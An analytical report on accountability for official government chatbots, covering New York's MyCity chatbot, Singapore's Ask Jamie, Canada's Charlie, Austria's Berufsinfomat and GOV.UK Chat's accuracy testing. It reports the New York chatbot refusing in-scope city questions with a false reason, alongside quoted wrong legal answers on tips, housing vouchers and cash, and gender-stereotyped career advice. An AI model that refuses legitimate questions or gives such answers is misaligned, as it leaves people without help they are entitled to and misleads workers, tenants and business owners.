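# Accountability when AI systems speak for public institutions

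## What does it mean for an AI system to speak for a public institution?

Courts, tax offices, city halls and national governments increasingly use AI systems to tell people what the rules are. Some of these systems are official chatbots, which an institution offers to the public under its own name. Others are AI spokespeople, synthetic faces or voices that present an institution's statements. Institutions also publish AI summaries, in which a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) condenses an official document. In the United States, the chatbots of the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have handled over 70 million interactions, according to *CIVI* (2026), a study of how AI search systems fail on civic questions.

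In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions. The New York City Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), promised them "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". When reporters asked whether a restaurant owner may keep part of her staff's tips, the chatbot answered yes, according to Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024). It cited a city payroll page, under which employers must report tips and employees who receive $20 or more a month must declare them to the employer. From this it concluded that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips".

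The chatbot's sentence contradicts the law. Under *Section 196-D* of New York's labor law, as published by the State Senate, no employer may "demand or accept, directly or indirectly, any part of the gratuities" that an employee receives. The statute is the authoritative text, meaning the version with legal force, which may be a statute, regulation, judgment or formal decision. The chatbot's sentence would have had no legal force even if it had been correct. Institutions make the same distinction for their own publications. The UK Supreme Court's press summary of *In the matter of an application by Martina Dillon* (2026) includes a note that the summary is not part of the court's reasons and that the full judgment is "the only authoritative document".

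The relevant measure is therefore fidelity, the degree to which a summary or answer matches the authoritative text, including its conditions and exceptions. Section 196-d has several. It does not apply to the checking of hats and coats, it lets waiters share tips with busboys, and it does not affect the fixed percentage that banquet halls add to a bill or the rules under which employers count some tips toward the minimum wage. A flat "no" would correctly answer the restaurant owner's question but could still mislead her about her wage bill. This would be an omission error, in which a true answer leaves out a condition or exception that changes what the person should do.

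### Who reads the words before the public does

How far an official-sounding statement can depart from the law depends a good deal on whether an official reads it first. The three arrangements in use differ on this point.

When an AI voice reads an approved script, officials have decided on every word in advance. The Arizona Supreme Court's video avatars read scripts that go to the justices for approval, and a court spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the avatars do not interpret rulings. A model may still be used to draft the script. Chief Justice Ann Timmer uses ChatGPT to turn an opinion into a plain-language script, which she then edits, according to Phoenix New Times in *Arizona court explained death penalty ruling with 'dystopian' AI video*.

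The amount of human review varies when AI summarises official documents. An English family judge, Her Honour Judge Hesford, used generative AI to make two simplified versions of a judgment for parents with learning difficulties, and appended them to it with the agreement of all parties. The parties' advocates could compare the versions with the judgment. *Family judge uses AI to explain ruling to parents with learning difficulties*, in Solicitor News, describes this as one of the first recorded cases. The Singapore Judiciary's *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users* announced a tool that summarises the papers in a dispute, not the tribunal's ruling, for magistrates and people who represent themselves. LawNet, a Singapore legal research service, summarises unreported judgments and uses an automatic "fact score", which measures each summary's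 factual consistency with the judgment, to decide whether the summary appears. It also marks paragraphs that the source may not support and terms that the model may have invented.

When a chatbot composes answers on demand, nobody can check the wording before a user asks a question. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, the agency's public record of the official British government chatbot it built, has a section headed "Human review". The only human in that section is the user, who sees which pages informed the answer and should check them. Staff write the chatbot's instructions, test it against model answers and review logged conversations, but the user is the first person to read any particular answer. Staff also cannot approve an answer once and rely on the chatbot to repeat it. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of the non-profit newsroom's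 2024 investigation of the New York chatbot, reports that the chatbot could give opposite answers to the same question on different occasions.

### How a chatbot composes an answer, and where it goes wrong

GOV.UK Chat is also a useful example of how these systems work, because its builders have described it in unusual detail. It opened to all users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026, after a 2025 test with at most 2,000 people (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. This is meant to stop the model from answering from its general training. Each step can go wrong in its own way, and an error at one step carries into the next.

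Before anyone asks a question, the system filters the GOV.UK collection of over 700,000 pages, removing document types that are likely to contain personal data. It then splits the remaining 100,000 or so pages along their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, or "chunks". If the filter removes a page containing a relevant rule, no later step can recover it. If a page is out of date, the answer will be too. A less obvious risk is that splitting may put a rule in one chunk and its exception in another. The developers keep the headings attached to each chunk, which shows the model where a passage sat on its page but does not restore the missing exception.

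When a question arrives, GOV.UK Chat checks it for personal data such as phone or card numbers, and a language model sorts it into a type: a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that GOV.UK content can answer. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the type determines how the system responds. If the model misclassifies a question, the system responds in the wrong way, for example by treating a request for advice as a factual query.

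The system then searches the chunks. A separate model has converted each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, and the system retrieves the chunks whose lists are most similar to the question's. A further layer re-orders the results to favour current and authoritative types of document. This method works well for people who do not use official vocabulary. But similarity measures whether a passage is on the same topic as the question, and a passage can be on topic without containing the answer. The search can match a question about *taking* tips to a page about *reporting* tips. New York's chatbot cited a page about reporting tips, so a failed search plausibly contributed to its wrong answer, though we cannot tell from the answer alone whether the city's pages contained the right rule.

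The language model then writes the answer. It receives the question, the retrieved passages and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that users normally do not see. GOV.UK Chat's instructions are to use only GOV.UK guidance. At this step the model can hallucinate, which means making a statement that its sources do not support. In the tip answer, for example, every premise about payroll reporting may be accurate, but the conclusion after "therefore" has no basis in them. The model can also omit information. Where GOV.UK has no complete answer, the system gives a partial one, which is helpful if the user can see what is missing.

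Finally, the system uses a language model again to screen the draft for advice, language, tone and quality, and shows the user only what passes. This filter can block a sound answer or let through a false one that is fluent and polite. The developers concede that no such application is "completely foolproof".

*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's guidance page for users, warns that AI tools can hallucinate and asks people to double-check answers against the linked pages. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes how a search engine gives ranked links that a person can inspect, while a language model gives one composed answer whose origin is harder to see. GOV.UK Chat's links partly restore the ability to inspect sources, but checking them demands a lot of the reader. If the restaurant owner had followed her link, she would have found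 a page that did not deal with her question, and she would have had to work out that this did not mean she had permission.

### Information, advice and decision

Officials defend such systems by pointing out that they only inform, and information does differ from advice and formal decisions. Information states a general rule. Advice applies the rule to one person's circumstances and indicates what that person should do. A formal decision, such as a licence, a refusal or a fine, changes a person's legal position and usually comes with some route of appeal. The Government Digital Service is careful to distinguish the three. GOV.UK Chat routes requests for advice separately and screens drafts for advice, and the agency records under the heading for appeals that the tool neither makes nor assists decisions.

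Information and advice are harder to separate in a conversation than in a form. "Can I take a cut of my worker's tips?" is a question about what the asker may do, so answering "yes" is effectively giving advice. The official record that limits GOV.UK Chat to summaries of guidance also promises users "personalised" answers. After the first reports of errors in New York, the city added a notice that people should not use the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that when reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

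Under this classification, an answer is not a decision, so no one can appeal it. The owner who keeps the tips receives a formal decision only if a worker later complains and an authority or a court finds against her.

### Who must explain the answer, and to whom

Whether anyone is accountable for the "yes" depends on what accountability means. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a definition narrow enough to test. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal penalties, since an ombudsman without power to punish can still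 secure redress. But if no consequences are possible, there is only what Bovens calls the "non-committal provision of information".

Transparency alone does not amount to accountability, because there may be no particular forum to scrutinise the published information. Informing the general public does not either, so a chatbot does not give an account of anything just by explaining the city's rules.

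Under this definition, the chatbot cannot be the actor responsible for the tip answer, since it has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose. The Department of Small Business Services launched it with the mayor, a spokesperson for the Office of Technology and Innovation defended it, a company called Nuvalence partnered on the tool, and Microsoft supplied the AI service and declined to discuss its role. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. He lists four ways for a forum to deal with it: hold the organisation responsible as a body, hold its head responsible, hold every member responsible, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Judging individuals works for a doctor's error but is poorly suited to a chatbot's answer, because no official wrote the sentence, and an inquiry could at most find who chose the model, who wrote its instructions and who judged it ready. Treating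 the city as a single actor is simpler and, on these facts, fairer, because the city offered the answer under its own name.

Journalists acted as an informal forum, of a kind Bovens recognises. They asked questions, and Mayor Eric Adams had to respond at a press conference, where he promised to fix the problems. The consequence took 22 months. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, named the chatbot among possible budget savings, and that the city had removed it by February 4, 2026. By then the administration that launched it had left office. This was political accountability, but it was weak and late, and it came about because reporters happened to test the system.

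The restaurant owner had a feedback form with a rating from one to five stars. By Bovens's test, this provides very little accountability, because nobody has to reply to her. The city also committed to deleting most conversation data within 30 days, so a forum that considered her case later might have had no record of what she had read.

### Whose speech it is

The institution's obvious defense is to say that the machine made the statement and no official meant it. The philosopher Philip Nickel anticipated this defense in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013). He distinguishes between composing a message and standing behind it, which human speakers normally do together.

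Some devices only carry messages. A telephone does, and a thermometer contributes too little to count as the author of its reading. Other systems produce content that no person composed. Nickel's example is a set of driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, which perhaps no human being had ever considered before the software generated it. He calls such a system a "speech actant", an original source of messages, provided that it is generally responsive to evidence and relevance and that its messages could in principle be insincere by design. (He imagines a navigation system whose engineers take a retailer's money to steer drivers past its coffee shops.)

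A machine can compose a sentence but cannot vouch for it, and Nickel finds it absurd to hold a computer to account for a promise or an assertion. Responsibility then falls on a person or an organisation, or on nobody. Nickel's solution is to treat the machine's words as proxy speech. For example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy whole wheat flour and leaves the details to her. She does the talking and the choosing, but he has to answer if someone asks why she bought it. An organisation that deploys a speaking system can be responsible for the system's speech in the same way.

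This fits the official chatbot well, and it implies that the city is not excused merely because no official composed the words. An avatar with an approved script is a simpler case, since it is a medium like the telephone. Nickel also classed machine summarisers as media, because they picked out sentences from a source and tidied them without making inferences of their own. That reason no longer holds, because a modern language model writes new sentences and can add a claim that the source lacks.

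The argument does not prove that responsibility *must* go to the deployer. Nickel says that legal and institutional norms partly settle the matter, and he worries about organisations that use the proxy to "muddy the waters". He imagines an airline that denies its sales are binding because its ticketing system missed a price rise and the sales did not reflect its intentions. New York's web page described the city's chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", which sounds as if the chatbot was acting on the city's behalf, but the city later put up notices telling people not to rely on its answers.

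### Where the institution's speech ends

An AI system is a public institution's proxy only if the institution has appointed it, so statements by other systems fall outside this subject. Suppose a search engine's AI overview gives last year's passport fee. The wrong fee is the search company's statement, even if the overview cites the official page, because the passport office did not choose the model, write its instructions or offer the answer under its own name.

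The passport office may still have contributed to the error. Governing's commentary *AI Is the New Front Door to Government. The Bots Need Help* argues that assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now answer many questions that people once took to official websites, and that they miss rules that agencies bury in PDFs and interactive calculators. A forum could reasonably ask the office to account for publishing a stale or unreadable page, but the overview would still be someone else's speech. If the office put the same model on its own website under its own name, the wrong fee would be the office's own statement.

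## What happened when official chatbots gave wrong advice?

New York City's chatbot gave wrong advice on other subjects besides tips. Its failures are unusually well documented because reporters, tenant lawyers, ordinary users and finally the city's own auditors tested it over almost two years. Chatbots in Singapore, Canada and Austria went wrong in other ways, and their institutions responded differently.

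### Wrong answers in New York

Officials meant the chatbot to help business owners comply with the city's rules. They presented it in October 2023 as a replacement for searching the city's website, though the auditors date the launch to September. At the October event, one speaker described business owners going through page after page in a "black hole of uncertainty" and said, "That is behind us; AI-generated answering is in front of us" (New York City Mayor's Office, 2023).

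The Markup published its first tests on 29 March 2024, together with THE CITY, a local non-profit newsroom. When asked whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, the chatbot answered that they do not. As Quartz pointed out, the city has banned discrimination by "lawful source of income", which includes rental assistance, since 2008, with some exceptions. The chatbot made the same mistake about Section 8 vouchers, a federal form of rental assistance, according to Brick Underground, a New York property site. A landlord who acted on either answer would probably have broken the law, and a tenant who had never used the chatbot would have lost a home. Similarly, a worker would lose money if an employer acted on the chatbot's answer about tips.

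The chatbot also told the reporters that a business may refuse cash. City rules have required shops to accept cash since 19 November 2020, and forbid them to charge more for it. The magazine Entrepreneur got the same wrong answer a week after the first report, although the chatbot was by then answering some of the other questions correctly. It also told Entrepreneur that the minimum wage was $15 an hour, when it was $16. The city's minimum had been $15 until the end of 2023, so the chatbot may have used a page that was correct when the city launched the chatbot.

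Before publishing, the reporters had alerted Legal Services NYC, which gives free legal help. Its housing director tested the chatbot and found errors about locking out tenants and about limits on rent, The Markup reported. After the story came out, other people tested the chatbot too. Jake Offenhartz of the Associated Press questioned it on 3 April for *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer may fire a worker who complains about sexual harassment, does not disclose a pregnancy or refuses to cut their dreadlocks. It also said that businesses need not compost and may put their rubbish in black bags, contradicting two of the city's best-known waste policies. It advised that a restaurant could still serve cheese nibbled by a rodent after assessing the damage and informing the customers.

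The answers about vouchers and cash are more dangerous than the one about cheese, which anyone could distrust without legal knowledge. A reasonable person could believe the voucher and cash answers, and only people who already knew the law or looked it up noticed that they were false.

### How the city defended the chatbot

Earlier in March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner of the department that launched the chatbot, had said on a panel that it had "garnered trust", according to a recording obtained by The Markup. Kim also mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds, and said, "That can't happen to government." Kim seems to have meant that it must not happen, since Kim then said that the city could not lose people's trust "even one time".

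After the first report, a spokesperson for the city's technology office told Engadget (2024) that the site marked the chatbot as a beta product, warned users about the risks and asked them to check its answers against the links. The spokesperson added that the chatbot had given "thousands of people" timely and accurate answers.

Mayor Adams made a different argument at a press conference on 2 April. He admitted that the chatbot was wrong in some areas, but said that developers have to put technology into real use to find its faults. Offenhartz quotes him as saying, "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done." The mayor's chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to the online map service MapQuest, which sent people the wrong way in its early days and later improved.

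This argument has some merit, because users phrase questions in ways that no test team would think of, and the city did correct some answers within days. But it works only for faults that testing before launch could not have found, and the minimum wage is about the first thing anyone would ask a chatbot for employers. The MapQuest comparison is also flawed, because a driver with bad directions finds out within the hour, but an employer who keeps part of the tips may find out years later, when a worker brings a claim. Until then, the employer has no reason to report an error. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

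The city changed the chatbot's web page before it fixed the answers. The original note had warned of content that might be "incorrect, harmful or biased". In the new text, the city called the chatbot a beta product, included a notice about legal and professional advice, and asked people to double-check everything. Later the city made visitors accept the chatbot's limitations before using it.

The city also seems to have restricted what the chatbot would answer. The Markup found that by January 2026 the page told visitors to ask only questions about New York City government. This kind of restriction is an easy remedy, because a chatbot that declines a question cannot answer it wrongly. (The Straits Times reported in *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) that the federal government's chatbot on America.gov also stopped answering some questions soon after its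 launch in September 2026, but those questions were political, and the dispute there is over who controls the answers.) However, it also leaves some people with legitimate questions without answers, and the auditors saw some of this.

### What the city's auditors found

The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, audited the whole MyCity programme, which had cost more than $100 million. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*, published on 30 December 2025, has a section on the chatbot. The auditors tested it themselves by repeating questions that the press had reported, trying new ones and using languages other than English.

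The auditors found that the chatbot still gave different responses to identical questions. When they asked whether a restaurant could put out its trash five feet from its property line, it replied that it had no information because its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics". When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. Small changes in wording also affected the responses. A question about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old" produced nothing useful, while "5 year old kid" produced a full reply, and writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the outcome. The auditors noted that this would most affect people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

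The technology office's own records showed that the chatbot had refused questions it should have handled, about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance. These are all city government topics, so the stated reason for refusing was false. The office had looked at 48 such questions from users, and the chatbot had failed to answer 23. It could not say who the mayor was. In March 2025 the city had added content from 311, its general information service, so by then the chatbot was refusing questions that the city had just equipped it to answer.

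The auditors and the office disagreed sharply about the chatbot's accuracy. The office claimed accuracy of over 95% week after week, with nearly no hallucinations and negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of recorded prompts. When they divided by the number of questions asked instead, the range for August 2025 fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office had also left out answers that its own staff had marked as having "Room for Improvement". Users asked a little over 2,200 questions in July and August, or about 1,100 a month, so the lower range would mean roughly 80 to 170 answers a month that did not count as accurate, even on the city's own data.

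The auditors and the office also disagree about user feedback. In those two months 70 people clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down", and 50 of them clicked down, which the auditors reported as 71% dissatisfaction. Fifty clicks is also about 2.3% of the roughly 2,200 questions asked, so the office probably got its figure by dividing much the same clicks by everyone who asked anything. This counts people who didn't click as satisfied, which the auditors rightly reject. But their own percentage describes only the 3% of users who clicked, and annoyed people may be more likely to click. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong, and satisfaction would be a poor guide to that anyway, because users may like a wrong answer, as the restaurant owner might well have liked the one about tips.

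The auditors' tests are also limited because they published examples without saying how many questions they asked or how many wrong answers they received. The tests did show that the office could not detect some of its own errors. Its weekly report for August recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors produced them by asking the same question twice.

The auditors recommended "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The office rejected the recommendation, saying it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. It also told the auditors that a generative system may not always be consistent, and that the office had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing, although that label suggests a temporary trial.

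### How the chatbot ended

The newsrooms' reporting, rather than the audit, seems to have led the city to end the chatbot. A spokesperson told The Markup that a member of the new mayor's transition team had read the reporting and suggested the chatbot as a place to save money. At a press conference on the city's $12 billion budget gap, Mayor Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. That is close to the nearly $600,000 the city reportedly spent building its foundations, and nobody has published a clear figure for running it. Mamdani conceded that the sum could not close the gap, but offered it as a sign of how the previous administration had spent money.

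By 4 February 2026, the city had replaced the chatbot with a notice that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to its main website. This wording suggests that the test ended as planned, and would not prompt a landlord who had relied on the voucher answer to check it.

Experts told Offenhartz in 2024 that other cities had avoided much of the trouble by limiting what their chatbots could draw on. The chief information officer of Los Angeles said the city closely curated its chatbots' content and did not use large language models. Singapore and Canada had both built similarly cautious chatbots, but both had failures.

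### Singapore: a stored answer to a different question

Singapore's Government Technology Agency created the virtual assistant Ask Jamie in 2014. By 2021 it was on about 70 government websites, and each agency had its own version. Ask Jamie interpreted the user's question and retrieved a stored response, unlike New York's chatbot, which wrote new text.

In October 2021 a visitor to the Ministry of Health's website asked its chatbot about Covid-19 and received advice on safe sex. Screenshots spread on WhatsApp and Reddit, where the original post got about 3,200 upvotes. According to Malay Mail (2021), one person wrote that their daughter had tested positive and asked what to do. The chatbot told them to use condoms or abstain from sex for at least the length of a female partner's pregnancy. When asked where to get an antigen test, it listed clinics that offered polio vaccine.

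The ministry disabled the chatbot on its site on 4 October, acknowledged "misaligned" replies and promised a thorough check. It pointed people with questions to a dedicated Covid-19 website. But other agencies kept using the same underlying assistant on their sites.

The ministry did not say publicly what had gone wrong. Mandy How (2021), in *MOH chatbot Jamie dispenses safe sex advice when asked Covid-19 questions*, quotes a general explanation from Jude Tan of Intnt.ai, a company that trains chatbots. Tan said people can phrase a question in many ways, and the chance of a wrong match rises as the number of stored responses grows. The text about pregnancy reads like genuine advice on another infection, perhaps Zika, which can harm an unborn child. If so, an official may have approved it, and the system matched sound advice to the wrong question. Approving the wording in advance protects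 the Arizona court's avatars, but it does not protect a chatbot that chooses which approved answer to give.

This institution was also the quickest of the four to act, because the error was obvious to a parent who asked about a sick child and read about condoms. If the chatbot had given an outdated isolation rule instead, nobody would have taken a screenshot, and the parent would probably have followed the rule.

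Two years later, the same Singapore agency was moving all government chatbots to language models instead of scripting them more tightly. It aimed to finish by the end of 2023, according to Yogesh Hirdaramani's *Is it time to say goodbye to 'Ask Jamie'?*. Language models handle varied phrasing far better, so the change should reduce crude mismatches of this kind, but it brings back the problem New York had with fluent answers that hide errors.

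### Canada: a chatbot with too little to draw on

The Canada Revenue Agency launched a chatbot named Charlie in February 2020, and its minister promised it would help taxpayers navigate the tax code. Charlie followed rules and did not generate text, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). By 2025 it was on 13 of the agency's web pages and had cost more than C$18 million, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), a repost of a National Post report.

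The Auditor General, who audits the federal government for Parliament, found the chatbot's weaknesses while examining the agency's telephone service. The auditors asked Charlie six tax questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports that Charlie got two right, while other publicly available AI tools with no special connection to the agency got five right. Charlie's replies also tended to be brief and give little context, which leads to errors of omission.

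Six questions are too few to estimate Charlie's accuracy precisely. Even if they were a random sample of what taxpayers ask, two correct answers would be consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The result supports the narrower conclusion that Charlie failed on ordinary questions that free tools could mostly answer.

At a committee hearing, Anthony Housefather, a member of Parliament, asked how the government's specialised tool could be worse than one that anyone can use. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, Auditor General Karen Hogan replies that the agency had given Charlie only general information on personal income tax, so it struggled with questions about business. The score of two out of six fits this explanation, since two of the questions concerned individual taxes, but the auditors did not publish which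 ones Charlie got right. Hogan's explanation does not involve a model inventing things. Charlie appeared on the agency's pages as a general helper, but its content covered only part of what the agency does.

Housefather also noticed that none of the recommendations mentioned the chatbot. The one on accuracy covered how the agency assesses and trains its human staff, and the others covered matters such as staffing levels, the telephone system and invoices. Hogan answered that an auditor should not tell the agency to drop or improve Charlie, because that was "a management decision". So the agency had to respond to the audit, but nobody formally required it to do anything about the chatbot.

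The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings in its committee briefing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). It said its generative chatbot would draw on more than 18,000 web pages by early November 2025, up from 6,000. More pages would help with the gap Hogan had described. *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that the new version scored about 90% in tests before release and that its accuracy in real use remained unverified.

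Telephoning the agency was not a reliable alternative. When the auditors called with general questions on individual taxes, staff answered accurately 17% of the time. The chatbot was tested on different questions, so the figures do not show which was more accurate, but they do show that replacing the chatbot with a person would not have been enough to give taxpayers reliable answers. The best answers came from outside tools, for which the agency is not accountable.

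### Austria: advice that depended on who asked

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, launched a careers chatbot called the Berufsinfomat on 3 January 2024. According to Amanda Previdelli (2024), in *Austria launches new chatbot to help job-seekers*, it combined the service's databases of occupations and training with OpenAI's models, and the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, presented it as quick, automated guidance for people of all ages. Users began mocking its odder answers on social media within hours.

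Eight days after the launch, the opposition members of parliament Lindner, Holzleitner and Kucharowits and their colleagues put the complaints to the labour minister in a formal question, *Inakzeptable Stereotypen und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI* ("Unacceptable stereotypes and bias in the new AMS AI"). The question reproduced two exchanges, in which a woman and a man each wrote that they had a child and had completed two apprenticeships, and asked which jobs would suit them. The chatbot suggested the woman become a special-needs or social educator, or perhaps a masseuse, and referred to an interest in people and children that she does not appear to have mentioned. For the man, it suggested work as a mechatronics technician, electrical technician or warehouse specialist, or in food sales.

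Other answers in the document follow the same pattern. A gay man who mentioned no interests received suggestions in fashion and design. A person with HIV read that employers should be ready to make adjustments such as assistive technology, which has nothing to do with the condition. The members of parliament argued that such statements conflict with anti-discrimination law.

These errors are harder to identify than a wrong minimum wage. No authoritative text lists the right job for a 27-year-old with two apprenticeships, and each answer is polite and plausible on its own. The woman could not have known that the man got a different answer. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares the two, which an individual user has no reason to do.

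The minister, Martin Kocher (2024), replied on 11 March with information from the AMS, and the reply is much more candid than anything New York published. The service's department for women's labour-market policy had joined the testing in December 2023 and reported gender-related problems. The contractor worked on them but could not resolve all of them to the department's satisfaction before release, and the AMS launched the chatbot anyway. The institution's own specialists had therefore found the fault before the public did, but they either had no power to stop the launch or did not use it.

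Kocher's answer also suggests how the stereotypes may have arisen. During testing, the developers had allowed questions outside the chatbot's field and had let it draw more on the model's general knowledge, whereas GOV.UK Chat is instructed to use only official guidance. A language model's general knowledge includes associations between women and care work, so relying on it more heavily probably made the stereotypes more likely, though Kocher does not say so. Nobody had loaded the texts of any laws, including those on equal treatment, because the AMS had never intended the chatbot to answer legal questions.

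Corrections followed on 5, 10 and 19 January. The team searched the roughly 140,000 questions asked by 20 January and picked out about 5,000 in which gender might have affected the answer. From these it built a test set of about 1,000. It then added an indicator that flags risky questions and a step that rewrites them in neutral form before the system searches for information. The developers tested for bias that slipped through and for questions flagged needlessly. Kocher conceded that changing the chatbot's instructions alone would not have been enough, and that errors could not be ruled out.

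One of the AMS's first responses to the press coverage made its chatbot harder for outsiders to check. The AMS had launched the web interface with its code open to view, for transparency, but on 5 January it hid the code as far as it could and made the server more difficult to reach directly.

The chatbot cost €275,160 up to the end of 2023, and the ministry expected to spend up to about €232,000 more in the first three months of 2024. It stayed in service. The OECD's *Berufsinfomat*, an entry in a catalogue of government AI projects, lists only one major update since, a redesign with changes to reduce gender bias.

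### Who caught the errors, and who heard about them

All four cases are known because someone outside the team running the chatbot looked at its answers and made them public. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate an error rate. They are also not a representative sample of errors, because believable mistakes usually go unnoticed while absurd ones spread on social media. Places with an independent auditor, a local newsroom or an inquisitive parliament will also produce more known cases than other places, even if their chatbots are better.

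None of the sources on these cases mentions an institution contacting people who had received a wrong answer. With an anonymous chatbot this would often be impossible. The AMS could find 5,000 suspect questions in its records, but to the benefit of users' privacy it stored no data on who had asked them, so it could not send corrections. New York's promise to delete most conversation data within 30 days had much the same effect. Better records might not have led to many more corrections, though. The Canadian auditors looked at telephone calls that the tax agency had recorded and reviewed, and found one in which the reviewer had identified an inaccuracy but the agency had done nothing to correct what it had told the caller.

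An agency doesn't need personal data to post a public notice. New York could have listed the answers it knew to be wrong, with the correct rule beside each, on the page where people had read them. Instead, it only warned about errors in general.

| Chatbot | Who detected the error | Who explained it | What followed | Were the people misinformed told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity, New York | Reporters and Legal Services NYC, in a story of March 2024; then users and the city's auditors | The mayor and the technology office, who defended it as a beta product | Some corrected answers, stronger disclaimers, narrower scope; removal by 4 February 2026 | No correction to users reported; general warnings only |
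| Ask Jamie, Singapore | A website visitor, through Reddit, in October 2021 | The health ministry acknowledged the replies without giving a cause; an outside specialist gave a general one | The ministry disabled it on its own site; other agencies kept it | No individual correction reported; the ministry pointed the public to its Covid-19 site |
| Charlie, Canada | The Auditor General, in tests published in October 2025 | The Auditor General, before a parliamentary committee | The agency accepted the audit and widened its generative chatbot's sources | No correction reported |
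| Berufsinfomat, Austria | The employment service's women's department before launch; users, the press and members of parliament after it | The labour minister, in a written answer to parliament | Three rounds of corrections in January 2024; the chatbot stayed in service | No correction reported; the service stored no data on who had asked |

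## How often are official chatbots wrong?

An error rate has to come from a sample of ordinary answers, including ones nobody complained about. Britain has graded such samples for GOV.UK Chat. In two public pilots over 18 months, more than 10,000 people asked the chatbot about 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's answers are now 90% accurate. The figure is credible as an average over all topics, but outside testers have since found tax answers that could cost people money.

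### What counts as accurate

The developers judge the chatbot on six criteria, which Government Digital Service lists as follows:

- groundedness: the answer keeps to the GOV.UK content that the system retrieved
- relevance and answer rate: the answer addresses the question, and the system deals correctly with questions outside its scope
- factual accuracy: every fact agrees with GOV.UK
- factual completeness: the answer includes all the necessary details
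- reliability: the system performs consistently
- reputational safety: the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content

An answer can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, answering New York's question about tips with just "no" would have been accurate but incomplete. Each new version of GOV.UK Chat had to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others.

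A second language model and human reviewers both grade the chatbot's answers against the criteria. Developers test each new version on questions with known good answers, and the second model grades the results. Automated grading makes it practical to repeat the test after every change, but the grading model may overlook the same exception that the chatbot left out. Subject experts and content designers from the agency and other departments also grade logged conversations by hand. The agency does not say how often the grading model and the human reviewers agree.

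For the headline figure, assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so an answer that covers two parts of a three-part question fails. The agency says that inaccurate answers are often right about some aspects of the question but omit others. The 10% therefore includes omissions and is not a rate of invented facts. The agency has not separated harmless omissions from harmful ones.

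The rule is also looser because it compares the answer with official guidance, which simplifies the law, and not with the law itself. A chatbot that faithfully repeats a web page will score as accurate even if the page omits an exception in the statute. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that GOV.UK Chat does not use all the official tax guidance, since its sources leave out the manuals in which the tax authority, HMRC, sets out the rules in detail.

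### From 76% to 90%

The agency gives 76% as its earliest accuracy score. In November 2024, Lord Vallance, a government minister, told Parliament that the chatbot's answers were accurate 80% of the time in the first test with users, a year earlier (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Both figures can be true if they describe different stages of testing. On either figure, the share of inaccurate answers has at least halved, provided that the graders used the same standard and similar questions throughout. The agency does not say whether they did.

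The chatbot changed a great deal in between. The first version used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and processed GOV.UK content a whole page at a time, so it sometimes could not answer when a page was too long. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) also reports a few hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Later versions split pages into sections and use Anthropic's Claude models. The agency credits the improvement to both its own data scientists and the better models, but does not say how much each contributed. If much of it came from the models, then the chatbot's accuracy depends partly on a supplier, and the agency has to measure accuracy again whenever it changes model.

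### Unanswered questions, slow answers and attacks

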